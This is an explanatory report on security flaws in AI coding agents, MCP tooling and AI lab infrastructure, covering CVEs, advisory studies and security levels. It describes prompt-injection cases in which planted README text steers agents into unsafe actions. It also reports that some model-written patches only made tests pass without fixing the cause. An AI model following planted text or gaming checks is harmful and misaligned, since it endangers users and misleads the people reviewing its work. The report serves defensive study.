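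A developer might download a stranger's open-source library and ask a coding agent to find out why it crashes. The agent runs the library's tests through a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Since the agent usually has the developer's own permissions, it can also read the source code of her other projects and the keys stored in her tools' settings, and use any company system her account can. If her account can publish code, the agent's changes can also reach the build system and, from there, other people's computers. An attacker who takes over the agent through a software flaw gets the same access.

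Passwords and keys can leak without an attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the commands a developer has approved in a file, including any passwords or keys they contain. Some developers then publish the file with the rest of the project. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials leaked this way in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

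### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, in November 2024. Without a standard, the makers of each agent would write their own connector for every database or calendar. With MCP, someone writes one program for a database, called an MCP server, which lists the tools a model may call and carries out the calls. Any agent with an MCP client can then use it. Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

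An MCP server can be local or remote. According to Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), MCP's designers originally had in mind a single application, such as Claude Desktop, talking to a server on the same computer. The settings for a local server contain a command that the client runs to start it. The two then exchange messages through stdio, the standard channels a program uses for input and output. The client reaches a remote server over the web, and the user may have to sign in first.

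In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison argues that MCP's tools are easier to audit and control than a shell with internet access. The tools do limit what the model can request, since one that only looks up orders gives it no way to delete files. But they don't restrict the server program, which normally has all of the developer's permissions when it runs on her computer. MCP's July 2026 revision simplified remote connections by removing the session that a client and server used to set up first. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026), Kale argues that the revision leaves developers to enforce security rules that the protocol used to enforce.

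### Settings inside a project

Coding agents read settings from the project folder so that a team can share them along with its code. Some settings start programs, so opening a stranger's project can run code, much as loading a pickle file can. Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts a new folder before it acts on the contents.

CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw in Claude Code's trust dialog. Code in a project could run before the user accepted the dialog, so a developer who started Claude Code in a stranger's folder might not have had a chance to refuse. Anthropic disclosed the flaw on October 3, 2025, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the first fixed version. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-33068, in which a project's own settings took effect too early and could keep the dialog from appearing, according to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026).

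Anthropic had already sent both fixes to users with automatic updates when it published the advisories. Unlike owners of Marimo and Langflow servers, those users didn't have to rush to install a patch before attackers exploited the flaws. Companies that test updates before installing them, or that build a specific version into their machine images, still had to install the fixes themselves.

### Requests from a web page

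MCP Inspector is an official tool for testing MCP servers. According to BeyondMachines, it consists of a web interface in the developer's browser and a proxy that runs on her computer and connects the interface to MCP servers. The proxy can start local servers, so it can run commands.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who was sending it requests, so a malicious web page could send one through the developer's browser, as in Ray and in Paperclip's local mode. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) classifies the flaw as missing authentication and scores it 9.6, which accounts for the victim having to do something, such as open a page.

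Researchers at the security company Tenable found the flaw in a tool with more than 38,000 weekly downloads. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*, Anthropic received the first report on March 26, 2025, and a second from Oligo Security on April 18. The CVE became public on June 13. Two teams found the same missing check within about a month, so an attacker could probably have found it too.

### Addresses and arguments that become commands

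Many applications, including Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, at first supported only local MCP servers. Their users used mcp-remote, a small local program that passes messages to a remote server. When the user signs in, the remote server supplies the address of the sign-in page, and mcp-remote opens it in a browser.

A flaw in mcp-remote let a malicious server run commands on a developer's computer. mcp-remote opened a web page by passing the shell a command that included an address chosen by the server. It did not mark the address as plain text. Because the shell uses spaces and special characters to separate commands, it could run part of the address as a command. The security company JFrog found the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, and published it in July 2025 with a severity score of 9.6. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

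The coding agent OpenCode had almost the same flaw, which became public in October 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) traces it to an outdated copy of a common package for opening web pages. Someone had reported the package's behaviour on Windows as a risk in 2023, and its maintainers had fixed it in a later version, but OpenCode had not upgraded. OpenCode versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 were vulnerable on Windows and Windows Subsystem for Linux, but only when the developer started a sign-in. An attacker could also exploit the flaw through an MCP server that was harmless when the developer added it, by later taking over the server or buying its lapsed domain.

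Pillar Security, which found the OpenCode flaw, proposed a score of 9.8. That looks too high, because a 9.8 in CVSS 3.1 normally assumes that the victim does not have to do anything. If the victim has to act and everything else stays the same, the score falls to 8.8.

An address that begins with "https" can still contain the command, so checking for that prefix does not prevent the attack. The Pillar researchers recommend avoiding the shell altogether, according to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). A program can instead start the browser directly and pass it the address as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets the address.

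Arguments passed separately to a program also need checking. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents in Python, starts Claude's command-line program and passes it the identifier of a session to resume. In CVE-2026-96620, the kit did not check the identifier, so the program could interpret a crafted one as an extra option. According to Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026), that option could define a new MCP server and so run a command. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, which affected only applications that accepted session identifiers from untrusted users.

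### OpenCode's unannounced fix

Pillar reported the OpenCode flaw on August 29, 2026. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed it on September 28 in version 1.18.33, but described the change as routine tidying and published no advisory. Anomaly told Pillar that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, and declined to request a CVE. Its security policy puts servers that a user has configured "outside our trust boundary".

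Anomaly said little about the OpenCode fix, so most users had no sign that they needed to update, while attackers could study the change in the public code. Automatic scanners still don't flag the old versions because the flaw has no CVE. Withholding details can deny attackers a head start, and the detailed Langflow advisory shows why a maintainer might want to do so. Anomaly could have released the fix quietly and then published an advisory a week or two later.

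Its argument about trust is also weak for remote servers. A developer who connects to a company's remote calendar agrees to send it requests and read the replies, not to let the company run programs on her computer. The nearly identical mcp-remote flaw did get a CVE.

### Whether launching a local command is a flaw

The argument is harder to settle for local servers, because MCP clients start them by running a command. Researchers at OX Security call this design a "critical, systemic vulnerability" and estimate that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, while Anthropic calls the behaviour "expected" (Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim*). An outsider can attack an installation this way only by influencing which command it runs, so the estimate partly assumes that the design itself is a vulnerability.

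Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes the same position as Anthropic. It states that a malicious local server needs no flaw to run code, because the user has already started the server. It also warns that the stdio connection is "not a sandbox", so anyone who wants to restrict a local server has to do so separately. However, the policy counts a problem as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach the faulty code through a remote connection. Anomaly's position on OpenCode is therefore less strict than the MCP project's position on its own software.

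OX proposed four changes to MCP, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists:

- clients would start only servers described in a manifest, instead of running any command in the settings
- clients would block high-risk programs by default
- developers would have to turn on an explicit "dangerous" mode to build commands from changing input
- marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

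A single fix to MCP itself could protect every product built on it. The "dangerous" mode would take little work to add and would resemble LangChain's option for its spreadsheet agent. Blocking high-risk programs would be less effective, because many legitimate servers are scripts that need a general interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Signed manifests would make it harder to slip in an unknown command, but a verified developer can still publish a flawed server.

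The security company Cantina takes a middle position. It accepts that the local connection is meant to start a process, but notes that setting up a local server is described in MCP's own guidance as a code-execution risk that calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. A product that starts a server without asking falls short of that guidance, even if the protocol works as designed.

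As with Ray's job interface, whether this is a vulnerability depends on who supplies the command. Anthropic treated it as one when the command could come from a downloaded project, a web page or a stranger's session identifier. OX's proposals would be most useful for products that let other people's input into the settings. Anthropic's answer is reasonable for developers who write their own settings.

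### AgentLens

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for security flaws in AI agents. It first maps the agent's code, recording its tools, model calls and other components and how they connect. It then marks existing protections and possible weaknesses on the map, identifying the weaknesses from public vulnerability databases and a Claude Code scan of the source. Next, it selects paths that lead from outside input to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or writing a file. For each path, a language model writes a test and a realistic conversation of up to five turns to deliver it. AgentLens runs the agent through the conversation and checks whether the agent broke a security rule. Human experts review the findings.

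The researchers tested five open-source agents that write or maintain software:

| Agent | Lines of code | Paths tested | Confirmed flaws | Published CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

An audit took 40 minutes on average. Of the 70 paths, 44 led to a flaw that the researchers could trigger. They have withheld the details of flaws that are not yet public, so outsiders can examine only the 12 with CVEs. Nobody knows how many flaws AgentLens missed in these agents.

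The researchers also tested AgentLens on OpenClaw, another open-source agent, using 20 flaws that were already public. AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model it ran on, found none, two and two in three attempts on its own. The researchers ran those attempts to check whether the model remembered the published flaws. The low scores make that unlikely, though step-by-step prompting might bring back more. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the map, because AgentLens did far more work and the paper does not give the lone model's instructions or budget. A separate test on Aider is better evidence for the design, because AgentLens found fewer flaws when the researchers removed the map's paths, the weakness marks, the record of protections or the longer conversations.

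AgentLens found more flaws than two earlier tools: AgentFuzz, which tests a running agent with single prompts, and Agent Audit, which only reads the code. In Langflow, AgentLens found 11 flaws, AgentFuzz found three and Agent Audit found none. In Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found three.

These totals depend on what counts as a flaw. The CVE records class six of the 12 published flaws as code injection, but in five of those the attacker plants text, for example in a project's README file, and the model follows it. The sixth is an ordinary weakness in the code, in which MetaGPT loads Python files from a project without a sandbox. In both Aider and MetaGPT, a hostile coding standard could lead the model to write unsafe database queries, yet the Aider record lists this as SQL injection and the MetaGPT record lists it as code injection. Including the Aider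 case, six of the 12 flaws depend mainly on the model following planted text, and a patch to the surrounding software may not fully fix them.

Some of the other flaws require the user's cooperation. In the test of CVE-2026-10177, a README file listed an internal cloud address as a source of documentation, and Aider tried to fetch it without checking where it led. But the user had instructed Aider to fetch that address, and Aider asks for confirmation first. The missing check is a real server-side request forgery flaw, and a developer might well approve an address that looks like documentation. It is still much harder to exploit than the MCP Inspector flaw, where opening a web page could be enough.

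## How often flaws are found, attacked and fixed

Cases such as Langflow's show how flaws arise, but not how common each kind is, how soon attackers exploit them or how many get fixed. Researchers have tried to estimate this from counts of public records, which cover only flaws that were found and reported.

### The weaknesses in 295 advisories

Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisory database for notices published between January 2025 and January 2026 that contained terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain", "vllm" or "mcp". The search produced 295 advisories about 133 software packages. They had 99 different CWE types between them, and these were the ten most common:

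| Type of weakness | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 |
| Slow text-matching patterns (CWE-1333) | 14 |
| Allocating resources without limits (CWE-770) | 12 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources (CWE-400) | 11 |
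| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 |

In code injection, a program runs an outsider's text as code, as the calculator did with eval. In command injection, it inserts the text into a command, as mcp-remote did with a web address. The catalogue splits command injection into two overlapping entries, so the exact ranking means little. Together, the two entries have 41 occurrences, well above the count for code injection.

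About 65% of the 295 advisories were rated high or critical in severity, compared with 46% of all CVE records from 2025, according to *SoK*, a review of AI's effect on vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). The two figures come from different databases, so the gap may partly reflect differences in who assigns the scores. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

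The researchers found no new type of code weakness, perhaps partly because people who file an advisory choose a type from an existing catalogue and would probably give a new kind of mistake the nearest old label. But the researchers also read 100 of the advisories closely and found nothing new in the code. Existing code checkers and coding rules therefore remain useful for developers.

### How hostile input reaches the flaw

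A CWE type describes the mistake in the code but not how an attacker reaches it. An advisory would list CWE-77 (command injection) whether an outsider sent a command straight to a web function or a model copied it from a document into a tool call, although requiring a login would stop only the first attack.

Shifat and colleagues therefore labelled 100 randomly chosen advisories a second time, using OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications. OWASP is a software security non-profit. Two people labelled each advisory independently, and an advisory could have several labels.

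The most common label was supply chain, with 44 advisories. It covers risks from outside models, data, tools and other components. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe, had 20, and prompt injection had 18. Leaks of sensitive information and unlimited use of resources had 17 each, and unsafe handling of a model's output had 12.

The combinations of labels are more informative than the totals. In seven advisories, prompt injection, unsafe handling of output and excessive agency occurred together. Hostile text influenced the model, the software failed to check the model's output, and a powerful tool acted on it. A developer could prevent such an attack by checking the output or restricting the tool, even if hostile text could still influence the model. The supply chain label is less informative because it is so broad that it includes an ordinary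 missing login in a program that other software relies on.

### What advisory counts leave out

Of the 133 packages found by the keyword search, 33 had no essential connection to language models, including Wasmtime, a general-purpose program for running code. The 35 advisories for these 33 packages are included in the table above but not in the OWASP sample. The search would also miss a flaw in a general library that AI software depends on if the advisory didn't mention AI.

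The hand-labelled sample covers only 100 of the 260 advisories in the pool, so a category that makes up 18% of the sample could make up roughly 12% to 24% of the pool. Small differences between categories are therefore not meaningful, and rare risks may not appear at all. For instance, none of the 100 advisories involved leaked system prompts.

Advisory counts also depend on how closely researchers look at a project, as with Langflow, and on whether the project pays for reports. A project with no advisories may be well written, or nobody may have examined it. The study is better evidence about which mistakes people report in AI software than about how often developers make them.

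### Flaws that need a language model

Another way to sort these flaws is by whether an attack would still work with the model switched off. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* to the 230 open-source AI projects listed on Huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities from three public databases, and five security researchers reconstructed how each attack worked.

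The researchers judged that 2,772 of the vulnerabilities were unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were in language-model software but could occur without a model's involvement, as with a flaw in loading a model file. The other 41 needed a model to act, for example by writing the code that caused the damage. They call these 41 "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, and the whole dataset LiLCVE.

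The 41 vulnerabilities are 1.4% of the total but 35% of those related to language models. The 1.4% figure is low partly because Huntr lists many general machine-learning projects and partly because the researchers excluded unclear cases. The 35% figure is closer to the share of model-related risks that Shifat and colleagues found. Both studies suggest that most attackers of AI software do not need to fool a model.

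In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or an expression that a model had written, as LangChain's early calculator did. Seven involved database queries written by a model, and another seven involved a model's choice of tools or tool inputs. In the remaining seven, the software displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely.

Just over half of the 41 flaws had a critical severity score, a larger share than in any comparison group. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gap. Like the score for the flaw in Langflow's CSV agent, these scores don't account for the chance that the model refuses.

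### Automated repair

Ma and colleagues tested whether AI could fix the 116 flaws. They gave five repair programs a description of each flaw, without hints about the solution, and ran each program with four models. A repair succeeded only if the software still built, blocked several versions of the attack and kept its normal functions. To make the tests repeatable, they replayed preset malicious outputs instead of running a live model.

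On average, the programs repaired 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model and 36.6% of the others. The best combination, the coding agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, did almost equally well on both groups, repairing 22 of the 41 flaws that needed a model and 42 of the 75 others. Across all the programs, the odds of repair were 42% lower for flaws that needed a model, but 22% lower after the researchers adjusted for programming language, severity and other factors together.

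The programs had the most success with flaws in how software interpreted a model's output, but only three of the 41 were of this kind. They also did fairly well when the software ran model-written code, probably because the dangerous call is easy to find. The hardest flaws were those where a page displayed a model's output unsafely, and 15 of the 20 combinations fixed none of them. Failed repairs most often kept the software working but left some way to carry out the attack.

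One flaw was in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data. The flaw let a model's database query create files on the server. The AI's repair banned certain words from queries, so it also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead put the check at the trust boundary, using the database's own permission check, which blocks the dangerous action however the query is worded.

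In a second study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex flaws. Both models rarely succeeded. Their patches often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that let the code pass the tests without removing the cause. Neither study shows the limit of what AI can repair, because both used models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026, and Mierczuk and colleagues chose difficult cases.

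Results from real use are more encouraging. Lbath and colleagues report that OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for the company's partners, had to roll back 0.53% of its fixes. A low rollback rate is an easier standard to meet, however, because people roll back an incomplete fix only after they notice the problem.

### Disclosures doubled in 2026

AI has also made flaws easier to find. Lbath and colleagues report 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total almost quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The year's total passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026).

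VulnCheck attributes most of this increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The records don show whether that is right, because most of them list no tool. Only 2.4% to 2.8% listed an AI system as the finder in each quarter of 2026. Another sign of AI's influence is that people and groups with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits for finding flaws in 2026, up from 51% in 2025.

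Clubic reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws has grown so much, many more are now exploited. Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, but their numbers are also rising. They found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

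### The repair backlog

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and lists many of them in a public ledger. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck examined the ledger as of November 2 and found that Anthropic had reported 4,866 of the listed flaws to maintainers, but only 217 were marked as fixed.

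The 217 figure is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated the same day, lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 disclosed, or about one in eight. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the reports were also recent, with 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appearing after early September (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

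Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings is a poor basis for judging maintainers, because most of the findings had never reached them. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and checked about 6,000 by hand. It has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, so those maintainers now have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

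Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to fixes in several programmes:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, selected AI findings, to October 2026 | 87 | 94% |
| Google's Project Zero, selected human findings, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automatic testing that projects sign up for, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot, automatic testing of Linux, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
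| Anthropic, reports reviewed by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, AI findings with OpenAI's backing | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Maintainers fix most reports when there are few of them or when the testing is part of their own routine, but they fix a far smaller share of those that outsiders send in bulk. This was already true of syzbot, which predates AI discovery, and AI has made the problem larger. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes also differ in how severe and reliable their findings are.

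The time needed for a fix has barely changed. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme, reports flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. In a sample of its cases, the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team was faster. In 2026 it took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

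Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for others. In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) reports that the change starts in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

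In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. A short disclosure deadline suits a company with a security team, but a small AI project may miss it. Attackers would then have the details before users had a patch, as happened with several SGLang flaws.

### Time to the first attack

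Attackers have been quick to try new flaws in AI tools. Sysdig recorded attacks on Marimo, LMDeploy and Langflow roughly 10 to 20 hours after the flaws became widely known. These are only three cases, and quick attacks are more likely to be written up than slow ones.

For software in general, Lbath and colleagues measured the time between a flaw's CVE record and its entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, the median time was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were in the catalogue on or before the day of the record.

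The much shorter times for AI tools in these figures don't show that attackers reach them sooner than other software, because the figures measure different things. Sysdig timed the first attempted attack, often on a decoy, while CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after it has reliable evidence of an attack. The Langflow flaw that attackers tried within 20 hours entered the catalogue eight days after its advisory, which is no faster than usual. The Ray flaw that affected Firefox and Safari users entered it almost nine months after the fix. A team that runs an AI tool should still expect some attacks within a day.

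Other measures of software in general show different trends. Google's security company Mandiant puts the mean time from a patch to the first known attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and five days in 2023. In 2025 the figure was minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came a week before the patch on average. AI cannot have caused most of this fall, which came before AI was finding flaws in real software.

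In 2026, the first public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record, up from one or two days previously. The amount of such code is a poor guide to danger. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's reviewers now often see fake AI-written exploits for well-known flaws, and that many of the projects they reject contain no exploit at all.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

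Defenders have an advantage when they can find and fix flaws in their own code before anyone else knows about them, and many appear to have done so in 2026. CVE records that software makers and projects issued for their own products rose 2.8 times, while those from outside organisations rose 1.6 times. Three large vendors also shipped many times more fixes than before. Attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to the company and knew of attacks on only two.

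Attackers gain most after a fix becomes public, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. In demonstrations described by Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic's model Mythos turned public browser fixes into working exploits within hours. Keeping the best models private delays attackers only briefly. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after Mythos reached Anthropic's partners. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

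Criminals have begun to use these abilities. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, and AI agents broke into MONAI Label servers through a zero-day. But the time from disclosure to a known attack has not fallen. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, but the records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

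For now, AI-assisted discovery probably helps defenders more where one company writes the software and updates it automatically, as with Chrome or Claude Code. Most agent frameworks and serving tools are in a weaker position because their code is public, so attackers can search it with the same models and study every fix. Their maintainers may also have little time to check reports, and users have to install updates themselves. Organisations are often slow to do this, and had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Verizon figures cited by Lbath and colleagues. Faster fixes do little for a server like VulnCheck's Langflow decoy, which an intruder entered through a flaw the maintainers had fixed more than a year earlier.

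## What a breach gives an intruder in an AI lab

The harm an intruder can do through a software flaw depends on what the compromised machine can access. A research machine in an AI lab may be used for minor tasks and still have access to much of the lab's most valuable work.

An intruder who gets into a notebook server through a flaw like Marimo's can copy the researcher's keys and use them without exploiting a second flaw. Even if the server contains only a half-finished experiment, the researcher who uses it needs keys to the storage that holds datasets and checkpoints, and may also have tokens for the code repository, experiment tracker and model registry. These keys often give broad access, because researchers reuse each other's data and compare each other's checkpoints, and a team may share one key.

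An intruder who controls one machine may be able to move easily through the rest of the network. Clusters are built for speed, and PyTorch's internal channels and many MLflow servers accept connections from any machine on the private network, so the intruder can use them as freely as staff can.

The first machine an intruder breaks into doesn't have to belong to the company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores passwords. That breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out. But being able to run code on a machine is not always useful. When RAND asked experts how likely various attacks were to succeed, it counted an attack only if it brought the intruder closer to the model's weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count.

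### What an intruder could take or alter

The weights of an unreleased model are probably the most valuable files in a lab. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief avoids the training cost and can use the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. The lab can't revoke the stolen copy as it could a stolen password.

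Training data and code are harder to guard than model weights because more people need them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on a few of them in a short conversation. The report lists 44 ways such knowledge could leak. An intruder on a research machine could read much of it without accessing the weights.

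An intruder might also interfere with training by changing the data, the code or a checkpoint. The lab could lose weeks of work, or release a model with a fault the intruder planted. Sabotage can be hard to recognise because training runs often fail for innocent reasons, and repeating a run does not reproduce the same weights.

Computing power is the easiest of these assets to turn into money. The intruders who hijacked Ray clusters mined cryptocurrency on them. Others use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". Intruders can do either without knowing whose machines they are using.

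### RAND's five security levels

The scale that people now commonly use to discuss AI lab security comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They divided attackers into five groups by resources and described the security level needed to stop each group. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

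| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted access to weights, two independent layers of security |
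| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production, eight layers |

Ordinary software flaws matter at every security level, but the defence against them changes. A lab at SL1 or SL2 relies heavily on installing updates promptly. From SL3 upwards, it must assume that an attacker may know of a flaw that nobody has patched, so it needs another layer of defence in case the first fails. SL3 also requires the code that handles the weights to contain as little outside code as possible. Typical AI software uses thousands of outside packages and falls far short of this requirement.

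The limit on output in SL4 relies on the large size of the weights. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the copy would take more than 11 days, which gives the lab time to notice. The connection could still carry over 150,000 words of text per second. The limit would help even if the intruder fully controlled the serving software, as long as that software could not change the limit.

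Some of the experts considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Their opinions on SL1 and SL2 were close, but on the highest levels they ranged from believing that SL3 would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses more than tested standards.

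RAND focused on theft of the weights and did not cover the protection of training data, code or model integrity. A lab could meet RAND's requirements for a high security level and still have weaknesses in those areas.

### Work on the highest level

In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching this level, Security Level 5, would probably require help from national security agencies. Several groups have since tried to work out how to reach it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, are helping to develop a technical plan and a standard.

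The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first released in March and updated in June, contains 43 controls. It adapts a NIST catalogue of security controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because a lab has to plan them years ahead. Rebuilding a data centre whose design assumes an open internal network takes much longer than patching a serving program, which a lab can do in a day.

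A second RAND project suggests that part of the goal is closer. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for running trained models and says it could be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. This is consistent with the later date in the SL5 standard, because a facility that only runs finished models can restrict its software and connections much more than a research cluster, where people change the code every day.

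Government standards are at an earlier stage. In the summer of 2026, NIST published a draft on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, which analyses threats and makes basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 work, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre. SL3 may be more urgent than SL5 for many companies, since it covers attacks by criminals and insiders.

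Labs at first said little publicly about their defences. OpenAI told VentureBeat in a statement quoted in 2023 that it offered outsiders its most capable models only through an API so that the weights and source code would "remain controlled". An API keeps customers from downloading the weights, but it does not stop someone who breaks into the server behind it. By 2024, some labs had published policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND found that these did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Lab staff now help write the SL5 standard, though this doesn't commit their companies to meeting it.

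### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of interference with training involved an insider. On October 19, 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training in a research project of its commercial technology team. The company's statement, quoted by Futurism, denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August. According to the South China Morning Post, the company also reported the misconduct to industry associations and the intern's university.

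The more dramatic details come from social media. Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* describes rumours that the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its resources and used malware connected with Hugging Face to damage a model, causing losses of tens of millions of dollars. TechNode (2024) reported another claim, that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs. ByteDance called these figures exaggerated but did not disclose its own estimate of the losses. Some news coverage still presented a figure as fact, including the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024), which gives the damage as $10 million.

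The method is also uncertain. PyTorch's announcement of restricted loading described malicious code in checkpoints, which would make this an attack through pickle files. Yicai reports that ByteDance confirmed the use of malicious code, but the passage Futurism quotes mentions only interference. If the checkpoint account is true, safer file formats might have stopped the attack. If the intern used permissions that came with the job, no patch would have helped, and the company would have needed tighter permissions and a reliable record of who changed what. On RAND's scale, protection against insiders begins only at SL3.

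### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

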